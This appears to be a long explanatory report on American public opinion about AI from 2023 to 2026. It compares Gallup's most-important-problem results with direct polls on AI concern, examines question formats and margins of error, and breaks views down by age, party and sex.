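# American Public Opinion on AI Risk and Public Attention to AI, 2023 to 2025

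## How polls measure concern about AI and attention to it

American pollsters began to ask regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Their results through the end of 2025 seem to conflict. Most people say AI worries them when a pollster brings it up, but about 1% or fewer mention AI or any other technology when asked to name the country's most important problem without a list of options.

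The gap between concern about AI and attention to it lasted into 2026. That September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival from AI. A week later, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), from the polling center AP-NORC, reported that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Yet when Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults its open question in July, only about three gave an answer in the technology category. All three results can be right, because the first two polls measure concern about AI, while Gallup's open question measures attention to it.

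### Five things that polls measure

Awareness is how much people know about AI, or feel they know. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) measures it with the question "How much do you feel you know about AI". In March 2026, 45% said a great deal or a good amount, compared with 47% in April 2025. Self-ratings depend heavily on the answer options. In a June 2026 web survey by Gallup (2026), 68% called themselves "very" or "somewhat" knowledgeable, up from 60% a year earlier. "Somewhat" is an easier claim to make than "a good amount". The two series also differ in trend, with only Gallup's showing a rise in awareness.

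Attention is what people read, watch and search for. Search records and audience figures measure it more directly than polls, which rely on memory. Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications firm, asked registered voters in June 2026 how much they had "seen, read, or heard recently" about several topics. For AI, 48% said a lot, compared with 36% for health care costs and access.

Concern is how worried people say they are once a question has raised the subject, as in Quinnipiac's question about human survival. Echelon Insights' *January 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) includes a related question, whether AI "will be more helpful or harmful for humanity" (a topline is a pollster's published list of questions and overall results). Among voters, 39% said helpful, 36% said harmful and 25% were unsure. Respondents had to weigh the good against the harm, so someone who answered "helpful" may still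 be frightened of AI.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's or a public's priorities. It is usually measured with Gallup's question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" A person who is very worried about AI may still name another problem, such as rent, because it worries them more.

Finally, polls measure support for policies. Echelon Insights asked voters to choose between two statements about AI. 63% preferred the statement that government regulation "is necessary to protect the public interest", and 22% preferred the statement that regulation could do more harm than good for a new industry.

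High attention does not guarantee high salience. Nearly half of the voters Narrative Strategies polled had heard a lot about AI, but in the same month Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) showed 1% of voters choosing it as the biggest issue facing the country.

### Open questions, lists and ratings

In an open-ended question, people answer in their own words and the pollster sorts the answers afterwards, so only what comes to mind in a few seconds gets counted. This puts new issues at a disadvantage, because people are used to thinking of the economy, the government or immigration when asked about a "problem facing the country". Allowing more answers helps only to a limited extent. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December 2025 poll on priorities for the coming year, let respondents list up to five problems, but AI did not reach the top ten, where the lowest entry, taxes,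 stood at 13%. Charts can also leave out small issues entirely. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) charted only answers given by at least 4% of voters.

A closed-list question supplies the possible answers, so people who would never have thought of AI may pick it when it is listed, and it will barely register if it is left out. The 15 issues in Echelon Insights' *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025) did not include AI, and neither did the January 2026 list. Respondents who wanted to name AI had to choose "Something else", which drew 4% each time for all unlisted issues combined. By June 2026 Echelon Insights had added AI as a sixteenth issue, and 4% made it their first or second choice. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) also reports 4%, with 2% putting AI first. Few people chose AI even when it was listed, which is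 some evidence that it ranks low not only because people forget to mention it.

Question format seems to matter less for the highest-ranked issues. Napolitan News Service (2026) uses both open questions and lists, and economic issues lead in both.

List questions also change over time. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* tracker has shown respondents the whole list since June 2025. Before that, YouGov had them rate the importance of each issue and then choose among those they had rated equally. A difference in an issue's share before and after the change may be due as much to the new procedure as to a change in opinion.

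In a rating question, respondents judge each issue separately, so they can give high ratings to as many as they like. In *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, Gracia and Shepard (2026) described a Pew survey of April 2026 in which adults rated 13 national problems. Majorities called six of them "very big". Adding up the shares for all 13 shows that the average respondent gave this top rating to nearly seven. Gallup's respondents, who had to name problems unprompted, gave an average of about 1.3 answers each in July.

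Most of the evidence that Americans worry about AI comes from rating questions, while the figure of one in a hundred comes from an open-ended question. Some of the gap is therefore due to the question format. A fairer comparison would have people rate AI, inflation and health care in the same set of questions, but Pew's list of 13 problems did not include AI.

### How Gallup's question works

Gallup has asked Americans some version of its most important problem question since the 1930s, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*. It asks the question monthly as part of the Gallup Poll Social Series, a set of telephone surveys of about 1,000 adults each. For the April 2026 survey, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 people by dialing random landline and cell phone numbers. At least 80% of the interviews were on cell phones. Gallup weights the answers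 so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, education, region and party.

Respondents may name more than one problem, and someone who says "inflation and AI" is counted under both headings. The published shares therefore add up to more than 100%. They totaled 143% in December 2025 and 133% in July 2026.

Gallup sorts the replies into about 45 categories, and the nearest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", is a rough fit. It could include complaints about smartphones, while a fear of losing a job to AI might be coded there or under "unemployment/jobs". The toplines include no coding rule that would settle which. People who use the series to measure AI's standing accept this imprecision. Mantic's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a forecasting question built on a survey by the group AI Digest, uses the technology category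 as a proxy for public attention to AI and would also count an AI category if Gallup created one.

A category can also combine opposite complaints. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that 20% named immigration in February 2026. Republicans in that group mostly meant illegal immigration and border security, while Democrats mostly meant the government's enforcement of immigration law. The technology category could likewise combine people who think AI is moving too fast with people who think the United States is moving too slowly. Other pollsters now use software for some of this sorting. AP-NORC used Canvs AI and had a person check the codes, while Napolitan News Service uses a tool built on Google's Gemini model.

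Gallup rounds to whole percentages and prints an asterisk for shares too small to round up to 1%. The technology category has alternated between the asterisk and 1%. In a sample of 1,000, four mentions appear as an asterisk and six as 1%, so two people can change whether the public appears to mention technology at all.

Gallup has kept the question's method through 2026. The April and July toplines show the same wording and telephone procedure, though the July sample was larger. As of autumn 2026, *Most Important Problem*, Gallup's running table of results for the question, still had the old technology category and no separate one for AI. Gallup stopped publishing presidential approval ratings in 2026, but a spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Gallup to stop tracking presidential approval ratings after over 80 years* said the Social Series would continue.

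A more relevant change came in January 2024, when Gallup moved its telephone interviewing to an outside company, ReconMR. Two call centers can get slightly different results from the same questionnaire, which pollsters call a house effect. Gallup ran parallel surveys in July, September and November 2023 and found no statistically significant difference on most results. It also aligned interviewing practices, including probing, which is how interviewers press for fuller answers. Probing matters for an open question because an interviewer who presses for a second problem will probably hear about more of the minor ones.

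Gallup still conducts its series on the top national problem by telephone because people answer differently when they read a question on a screen (a mode effect). Its tests since 2021 confirmed that moving to the web could disturb many long-running trends. Its June 2026 survey of attitudes to AI, with 3,152 adults, ran on the web. Gallup's figures on AI attitudes and on the top national problem can therefore differ in mode as well as in question.

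### Samples and margins of error

A margin of error says how far a poll's result is likely to stray from the true figure merely because the pollster interviewed a sample. At the usual 95% level of confidence it is

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of interviews, p is the share giving an answer, and d is the design effect, the price in precision of weighting and complex sampling. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, the design effect was 1.68. That makes the sample about as informative as 790 perfectly random interviews, and the margin for a share near 50% comes to about 3.5 points instead of 2.7.

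The margin of error that pollsters report, ±4 points in Gallup's case, applies to shares near 50%. For an answer that 1% of 1,000 people give, the same design effect yields a margin of about 0.8 points, although the formula is crude this close to zero. A reported 1% is therefore compatible with a true share of about 0.2% to 1.8%. The margin for a change between two months is larger, around 1.1 points, so a one-month move from an asterisk to 1% is not evidence of a trend. Averaging four months, as the AI Digest measure does, cuts the margin roughly in half.

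Margins of error are wider for smaller groups of respondents. In AP-NORC's December 2025 poll, the margin was 4.0 percentage points for all adults, 6.0 for Democrats and 9.1 for independents.

A traditional margin of error assumes that the sample was drawn at random. For a probability-based sample, the pollster picks names, addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list covering nearly everyone. Pew recruits its panel by writing to random addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and selects the adult in each household with the next birthday. A volunteer panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys. The pollster can weight their answers so that the sample matches the country in age, race or party, but cannot calculate any given American's chance of taking part. Narrative Strategies gives a "comparable estimate" of ±3.0 points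 and notes that a traditional margin does not strictly apply to its sample.

The difference is real but has shrunk, because most people pollsters select at random never take part. After refusals and dropouts, the cumulative response rate was 3% for Pew's April 2026 survey and 2.6% for AP-NORC's poll. Both also depend on weighting. Polls about AI need particular care because people who volunteer for online surveys may spend more time online than their neighbors and encounter AI more often. Pew counters this by weighting on how often people use the internet and by interviewing some panelists by phone.

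### Answers that depend on the wording

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, out of politeness or to finish the survey faster. This agreement bias raises support for any statement in an agree-or-disagree format, including alarming ones about AI. People clearly still respond to the content, though. In Echelon Insights' January 2026 survey, 89% agreed that they were paying more and getting less for everyday goods, while 61% agreed with the same statement about transportation. Pollsters usually address agreement bias by asking people to choose between two opposing statements, as Echelon Insights did for AI regulation.

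The result for regulation, 63%, is well below the 86% who supported independent safety standards for AI companies in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll. The difference can't be attributed entirely to format, because the proposals also differ and the polls were eight months apart.

People also answer poll questions about things they have never thought about. Survey researchers have found that a sizable minority will give an opinion on laws that do not exist. This can easily happen in polls on AI policy. When Echelon Insights asked voters in January 2026 how much they had heard about President Trump's recent actions on AI, including a national action plan, 44% said nothing and 29% said a little. If asked whether they approved of the plan, some of these voters would still have given an opinion. People who make up an answer on the spot draw on their general feelings about technology, government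 or the president, so their answers are not random, but they shift easily with the wording. An explicit "unsure" option filters out some of these answers.

People with an interest in a poll's result often choose its wording. Campaign groups commission some of the polls on AI. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, has done so since 2023. Established pollsters also work with partners. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, on its survey on AI governance, in which majorities favored government regulation and independent expert testing. Gallup has also partnered on AI with Telescope, whose chair interpreted the findings in a Gallup press release as highlighting an "urgent need" for government and business to work together.

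A sponsored poll can be accurate, and its interviewing may be as good as any other poll's. But a sponsor can choose the subjects, put a worrying or reassuring introduction before the key question, leave out the costs of a policy, or publicize only the two best results out of thirty. Readers can check for these problems by reading the full questionnaire in the order respondents saw it. If the pollster has released only a summary, the percentages deserve less weight.

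## Where AI ranks among the country's problems

In December 2025, 1% of adults in Gallup's monthly survey named the advancement of computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The government came first at 26%, followed by immigration at 19%, the economy in general at 17% and inflation at 11%. Nineteen named categories drew more mentions than technology, and fifteen others tied with it at 1%.

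That was technology's highest monthly share of the autumn. In October and November it was marked with an asterisk, meaning less than half a percent. The research group Epoch AI gives an average of about 0.625% for late 2025, or about six people in a poll of 1,000, compared with 0.38% for September to December 2024 and 0.45% for March to December 2024. By comparison, between 33% and 44% of respondents named some economic problem in each of the last four months of 2024 (Gallup, 2025).

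There is less evidence for 2023. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) includes a note from the end of 2024 that answers naming technology had "started to surface" in the preceding months, at around 0.5% or below. This suggests that very few people gave such answers in the first year after ChatGPT's release. In every month of 2023, between 29% and 38% of respondents named economic problems.

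The table gives Gallup's results for the twelve months to September 2026, in percent.

| Month | Technology | Jobs | Government | Immigration | Economy in general | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | under 0.5 | 1 | 28 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Nov 2025 | under 0.5 | 2 | 27 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Dec 2025 | 1 | 3 | 26 | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| Jan 2026 | under 0.5 | 2 | 32 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Feb 2026 | under 0.5 | 2 | 29 | 20 | 11 | 8 |
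| Mar 2026 | under 0.5 | 3 | 28 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
| Apr 2026 | 1 | 2 | 28 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| May 2026 | under 0.5 | 1 | 26 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Jun 2026 | under 0.5 | 3 | 26 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Jul 2026 | under 0.5 | 1 | 28 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Aug 2026 | 1 | 2 | 25 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Sep 2026 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 11 | 13 |

Technology stood at 1% in September 2026, the same as in December 2025, though other categories grew sharply within two months. Immigration doubled from 10% to 20% between January and February 2026. War in the Middle East went from an asterisk in February to 8% in April, after the United States and Israel launched strikes on Iran, which Fox 29's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* dates to February 28.

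### Whether the rise since 2024 is real

Gallup publishes whole percentages, so an average like 0.625% has to come from somebody's decision about what an asterisk is worth. The forecasting measure behind the figure averages the four latest months. If each asterisk counts as half a point, and September 2025 had an asterisk too, the sum is

(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.625

The same convention reproduces both 2024 averages if nine of the ten months from March to December had an asterisk and nobody mentioned technology in one of the last four. The ten-month average is then 4.5 / 10 = 0.45, and the four-month average is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375, which rounds to 0.38. Because the convention matches in all three cases, I think there is little doubt that these averages come from rounded entries.

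If so, the whole rise from 0.38% to 0.625% comes from one month in four, because late 2025 had a month at 1% where late 2024 had a month with no mentions.

Counting an asterisk as half a point gives it the highest value it can have. In July 2026 an asterisk stood for about three people out of 1,200, or 0.25%. If each asterisk counts as a quarter of a point, the two averages fall to about 0.19% and 0.44%. Because of rounding alone, the late-2024 average could be anywhere from just above zero to 0.375%, and the late-2025 average anywhere from about 0.125% to 0.75%. These ranges overlap, so it is possible that slightly fewer respondents named technology in late 2025 than a year before.

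Sampling error comes on top of the rounding. Taking the averages at face value, and treating each as a single sample of 4,000, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/4,000 + p₂(1 − p₂)/4,000) ≈ 0.16 points

where p₁ is 0.38% and p₂ is 0.625%. The rise of about 0.25 points is roughly 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in eight. The usual standard for calling a change real is about two standard errors. In people, the comparison is 15 out of 4,000 against 25 out of 4,000.

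Even that overstates the evidence for a rise, because the formula assumes perfectly random samples. With the Annenberg survey's design effect of 1.68, the rise shrinks to 1.2 standard errors. The average would have had to reach about 0.8%, or 33 people in 4,000, before it became hard to attribute the rise to chance.

Respondents also gave more answers than usual in December 2025, 143 per 100 people compared with 137 in November, which tends to raise the percentages for minor categories. China, international problems, corporate corruption and disease all rose from an asterisk to 1% that month, along with technology. Three other small categories fell.

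The table above could also have come from a year in which the share of adults naming technology never changed. If that share had been 0.38% in all twelve months, samples of 1,000 would have included an average of 3.8 such adults. About one monthly sample in three would have included five or more by chance, enough for Gallup to report 1%. Gallup actually reported 1% in four of the twelve months. Two such months in a row, like August and September 2026, would occur somewhere in a twelve-month period about two times in three.

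The strongest evidence for a rise is the difference between late 2024 and the summer of 2026. Under the half-point convention, the average for June to September 2026 is 0.75%, twice the late-2024 figure. The difference is 2.2 standard errors by the simple formula and 1.7 after applying the same design effect. A slow rise over the two years is therefore plausible but not established. The series rules out a large rise, because even an increase to 3% or 4% would have been easy to see.

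### AI beside climate change, guns and abortion

The public can care about an issue that gets only 1%. In Gallup's December 2025 survey, the environment and abortion each got 1%, and guns got less than 0.5%. Foreign trade also got 1%, even though tariffs had been constantly in the news that year.

Gallup published the number of people behind each percentage in its July 2026 survey, which allows a finer comparison. Out of 1,200 adults, after weighting, about 331 named the government, 141 immigration, 18 abortion, 9 the environment, 7 terrorism, 3 technology and 2 guns.

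The question measures what is uppermost in people's minds, so Americans can have strong views on abortion or guns and still rarely mention them. For most people, in most months, that is the government, immigration or the economy. Fox 29 reports that mentions of government have averaged 27% since President Trump returned to office, compared with 10% from 2000 to 2016. People give fewer than one and a half answers each on average, which leaves little room for other issues.

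The small categories have different histories, however. Abortion has been a leading issue in recent years and could become one again. In AP-NORC's December polls, which let people list up to five problems, the share naming abortion or women's rights was 2% in 2020, 16% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. AI has never been a leading issue, so its 1% is harder to interpret. It might be the early stage of a new issue or the level at which a minor one stays.

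Binksmith and colleagues use Gallup's April 2025 results to show what modest growth would mean. Race relations, education, crime, foreign policy and war in general each stood at 2%, so doubling from 1% would put technology level with some of the most familiar subjects in American politics, though still far behind the leaders.

### What changes when people can list five problems

Gallup's question leaves out the problems people would have named second, third or fourth. AP-NORC's December 2025 poll, which has five answers per person, is the best check on this. AP-NORC asked about the problems facing the United States and the world, and "which problems would you like the government to be working on" in 2026.

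In the full results from AP-NORC (2025), the category "Technology/social media/AI" drew 3%, or 27 people. Given the poll's reported precision, the margin of error is about 1.4 points. More than 30 specific categories ranked higher, from immigration at 44% down to guns and abortion at 4% each. Infrastructure, energy and term limits also drew 3%, and veterans' issues ranked just below them.

AP-NORC's 3% for technology is three times Gallup's figure for the same month, but its respondents also gave about three times as many answers. The published shares add up to roughly 4.4 answers per person, against 1.4 in Gallup's survey. Technology makes up about 0.7% of all answers in both polls. The comparison is rough because the shares are rounded, but it gives no sign that many Americans rank AI second or third among their concerns and leave it out when asked for only one.

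Climate change is a widespread secondary concern, which few people put first but many more include when they can list several problems. It tied with technology at 1% in Gallup's survey, yet 12% of AP-NORC's respondents listed it or the environment. AI did not show this pattern in December 2025.

The AP-NORC category also covers more than AI. It would include both a parent who wants the government to keep children off social media and someone who fears losing control of advanced AI. The share for AI alone may therefore be well under 3%, unless many AI answers were counted in other categories.

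Other differences between the two polls could also have affected their results. AP-NORC asked what problems the government should work on, so someone who worried about AI but saw no role for government might have left it out. Its mention of problems of "the world" might have had the opposite effect, by bringing global risks to mind. Of AP-NORC's 1,146 respondents, 1,084 answered on the web, where they could take their time, while Gallup's spoke to an interviewer.

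AP-NORC's comparison with December 2023 and December 2024 covers only the leading issues, and technology was not among them in 2025, so this series has no trend data for AI.

### Polls that ask for one issue, or supply a list

RMG Research (2026), which conducts polls published by Napolitan News Service, asks for the most important issue "in just a few words". In mid-January 2026 the economy led with 28%, followed by politics at 23% and immigration at 20%. Climate had its own category with only 1%, but AI did not, so any answers about it were probably among the 6% marked "Other". The question asks for a "political issue", which may discourage people from naming AI if they think of it as a matter for companies or scientists.

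Other pollsters give respondents a list of issues. In Echelon Insights' *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025), 1,011 voters picked the biggest issue from 15 options, then the second biggest. Few respondents chose AI on the later lists that included it. It was the first choice of 1% in Echelon Insights' June 2026 survey and 2% in Puck's July poll, and adding second choices brought it to 4% in each.

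Some concern about AI may not show up in people's first choices. In the June poll, about three people named AI second for each one who named it first, but in July the ratio was about one to one. Given the sample sizes, both ratios are based on a few dozen people at most.

When respondents must choose a single top issue, they pick AI only if they think it matters more than the cost of living, health care and immigration. AI can score well more easily in pairwise comparisons, where a pollster shows two issues and asks which matters more. An issue can do well there by beating other minor ones, even if it would lose to inflation every time. AI can therefore rank far higher in such a poll than its share in Gallup's survey would suggest, without the two results contradicting each other. Even in Gallup's July figures, three mentions would have been enough to put AI ahead of guns.

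A rating question would be an even easier test, but Pew Research Center (2026) did not include AI in its list of 13 national problems, so its survey doesn't show where AI ranks.

### Whether AI worries are hidden under other headings

A person who fears that AI will take their job may say "jobs". Someone who blames data centers for a higher electricity bill may say "prices". If many people answer this way, the 1% figure for technology understates how much the public thinks about AI.

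Answers do move between headings. In AP-NORC's polls, mentions of inflation fell from 29% to 17% between December 2024 and December 2025, while mentions of the cost of living rose from 8% to 18%. Much of that shift is probably the same worry in different words. Worry about AI could also be counted under other headings, though how much is unclear.

Some people who told Gallup that jobs were the country's top problem may have been thinking of AI, but few people named jobs at all. In December 2025, 3% named unemployment or jobs. Even if all of them were thinking of AI and none also mentioned technology, the combined total for jobs and technology would be about 4%, level with health care and poverty and well behind inflation. In July 2026, about 10 of 1,200 people named jobs and 3 named technology, which lowers the maximum to 1.1%.

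The trend doesn't support the objection either. The share of people naming jobs as the country's top problem stayed between 1% and 3% in the twelve months to September 2026 and ended where it began. It should have grown if fear of automation were spreading and people were reporting it as a jobs problem. Americans were gloomy about work during this period. The share of adults telling Gallup that it was a bad time to find a quality job rose from 45% in January 2025 to 63% that November, and it was 63% again in April 2026. AI may have contributed to that gloom, but few people called jobs the country's top problem.

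AP-NORC's question, which allows five answers, leaves much more room for concern about AI to be counted under jobs. In December 2025, 14% listed unemployment or jobs, up from 11% in each of the two previous years. The increase was larger among independents, from 14% to 23%, though the poll interviewed only 224 of them. The three-point rise among all adults is within the margin of error for a change between two such polls, which is close to four points. Still, if even a quarter of the people who listed jobs had AI in mind, adding them would more than double the 3% in the technology category. AP-NORC's published tables don't break down the jobs answers by cause, so they can't show how many of these people were thinking of AI.

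Electricity is a weaker candidate. In the same AP-NORC poll, 69% of adults said they had recently paid higher prices than usual for it. But 74% said so in the first days of December 2022, the week ChatGPT came out, when almost nobody would have attributed higher bills to AI. The share reporting higher gasoline prices fell much further over those three years, from 83% to 49%, so something kept electricity prices on people's minds, and data centers may be part of the reason. Yet when respondents listed problems for the government, only 6% mentioned gas prices or energy costs, and 3% mentioned energy as a policy issue.

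It is harder to set an upper limit on how many general complaints about prices involve AI, because such complaints are so common. Inflation alone drew 11% in Gallup's December survey, and a few of those people may have had data centers in mind. Government, the largest category, probably includes very few answers about AI. According to Fox 29's account of Gallup's February 2026 results, most Democrats who named government pointed to Trump or to problems they associated with the administration, while Republicans more often criticized Democrats, corruption or gridlock.

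Someone who answers "jobs" while thinking partly of AI has named the harm they fear without naming AI as a cause. That person may be open to a campaign's message about AI. But a measure of salience should keep the answer in the pollster's category, because a voter who wants jobs protected may be satisfied by tariffs, tax cuts or lower interest rates, which have nothing to do with AI.

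## How worried Americans are when asked about AI directly

When asked directly, about half of Americans say that AI worries them more than it excites them. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether "the increased use" of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the results in percent, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The last four columns show the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

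| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

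Pew interviewed 5,410 adults in 2024, 5,023 in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026, all from its probability-based panel. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) dates the 2022 survey to mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey to around August 1. Nearly all of the increase in concern therefore came within eight months. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and these small changes could be due to chance, since the margin of error was 1.6 points in 2025.

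### Why Gallup's results moved when Pew's did not

Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In the other series, worry hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

Results by age help reconcile the Gallup and Pew findings. Among adults under 30, the share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, young adults became more negative while the national figure fell, so older adults must have become much less negative. If people under 30 are about a fifth of all adults, the share among everyone else fell from roughly 42% to 30%. Pew's results moved in the same directions over those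 two years, rising five points among adults under 30 and falling seven among people aged 50 to 64. The two pollsters' results differ mainly in how much older adults' views changed.

Question wording probably explains part of that. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm or more good, and about half of respondents choose the middle answer, so a modest change of mind can move someone out of "more harm". Pew asks how people feel about the *increased* use of AI. A person who tried ChatGPT in 2024 and found it harmless might stop telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good, but still tell Pew that the spread of AI makes them uneasy.

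Gallup's figures begin in 2023, the year Pew's figure jumped, so they probably start from a high point. They can't show whether the 31% in 2025 was still above the level before ChatGPT. The rise to 39% in 2026 is too large to be due to chance, even if Gallup interviewed only 1,000 people each year. Pew's figure rose by only two points over the same period.

Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, and these changes nearly canceled out in Pew's national total. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) report that concern among Republicans fell by nine points over that period, to 50%. Among Democrats, it rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

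Other measures add to the mixed picture for 2023 to 2025:

- Awareness rose. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI went from 33% to 47% in Pew's surveys.
- Expectations about jobs barely moved. In Gallup's surveys 75% expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs in 2023, and 73% did in 2025.
- Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved in Gallup's surveys, reaching 31% in 2025, before slipping to 27% in 2026.

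The claim that Americans grew more worried about AI "since ChatGPT" is therefore right if the comparison starts in 2022. From 2023 to 2025, worry grew among young adults and Democrats but not in the country as a whole.

### What people worry about

Job loss is among the harms Americans most often expect from AI. The share who told Gallup that AI will reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Pew, which asks about the next twenty years, found an increase from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Pew's figure may be lower partly because its respondents can say they are not sure, as 14% did in 2026.

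Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked about a less severe and more likely event, losing a job or having hours cut because of AI. Of all adults, 29% were worried and 30% said they were not working, so about 41% of those with jobs were worried. Only 10% of all adults were very worried.

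Privacy worries people about as much as jobs do. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% more secure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely impact over ten years in 13 areas, seven of them in early 2026 and six that summer. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, with 69% expecting a negative impact and 6% a positive one. The figures were 61% and 11% for children's safety online, 58% and 12% for employment, and 51% and 12% for the accuracy of online news. Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%.

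People's concerns about AI rank differently when they explain them in their own words. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 adults to rate AI's risks and benefits for society, and 57% rated the risks high or very high, while 25% rated the benefits that way. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) groups the reasons this 57% gave. The most common, at 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 18% mentioned misinformation, and 17% mentioned the difficulty of keeping AI under control. Job loss, which large majorities expect when asked about it, was not the most common reason.

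The most common answer came from only about 15% of all adults (27% of 57%). More people agree with it when a pollster suggests it. In the same survey, 53% said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 50% said it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Many Americans are concerned about AI, but their concerns are divided among many different harms.

The order of concerns changes again when a survey gives vivid examples. In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 members of an online panel to rate their concern about eight possible outcomes from 1 to 7 (*Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, 2025). Respondents were most concerned about realistic fake photos and audio meant to sway an election, with almost 40% "extremely concerned" and another 18% "very concerned". Scams by AI-generated phone calls or messages came second, and robots as caregivers for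 the elderly were near the bottom. The survey took place six months before a presidential election, which may partly explain why election fakes ranked first.

People also see more danger for others than for themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults from an online panel in October 2025. On a five-point scale, 49% chose one of the top two levels of risk for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. The risk to the average American should be close to the average of the risks people see for themselves, so the 11-point gap suggests that many respondents think they will be luckier or more careful than most.

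The Wisconsin survey also has one of the period's more favorable results. When asked about AI *in science and technology*, 45% agreed that it would make life better for the average person and 35% that it would make life worse. Respondents first read a definition of AI that mentioned medical research, self-driving cars and apps that recommend music. People thinking of those uses will probably answer differently from people thinking of chatbots. In February 2026, 29% of Pew's respondents named chatbots as the first kind of AI that came to mind.

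### Differences by age, party and sex

Until 2024, the oldest Americans were clearly the most concerned in Pew's series. By 2026, adults under 30 had nearly caught up, at 55% against 59%. On other questions, young adults are already the most negative. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next twenty years, compared with 35% of those 65 and older. In the Wisconsin survey, 57% of those aged 18 to 25 saw a high risk to society, compared with 44% of those 65 and older. A December 2025 Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters found that 54% of those under 30 expected AI to increase income inequality, compared with 33% of those 65 and older.

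Some of this gap comes from older people being more likely to say they are unsure. In Pew's February survey, 21% of the oldest group were unsure about AI's impact on society, compared with 8% of the youngest. Among those who gave an opinion, about 52% of the youngest and 44% of the oldest expected a negative impact, which cuts the gap from 13 points to 8.

Young adults have also become more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2024, 61% of them told Pew that it would, a smaller share than in either of the next two age groups. By 2026 the share had risen to 73%, about the same as among people aged 30 to 64.

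Party made little difference to general worry in 2025. Besides Pew's 50% and 51%, Eom and colleagues found that 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats saw a high risk to society. Palm and colleagues found no relationship between party and concern in 2024 after allowing for other characteristics. The parties differed more in 2026 surveys, especially on questions that involved the government. In September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly.

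Views of the president probably account for some of this. The White House changed hands between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, and the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose 20 points to 74%. Overall confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly did not change, but a party gap opened, with 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacking confidence in 2026.

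Women are more worried than men in most of these surveys, though the gap is modest. In February 2026, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative impact on society. When Pew asked about respondents' own lives, 33% of women expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one, while men divided almost evenly (27% negative, 29% positive). Palm and colleagues found that women's average concern was about a quarter of a point higher than men's on their seven-point scale, after allowing for use of AI tools, education and attitudes to science.

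### Whether familiarity reduces worry

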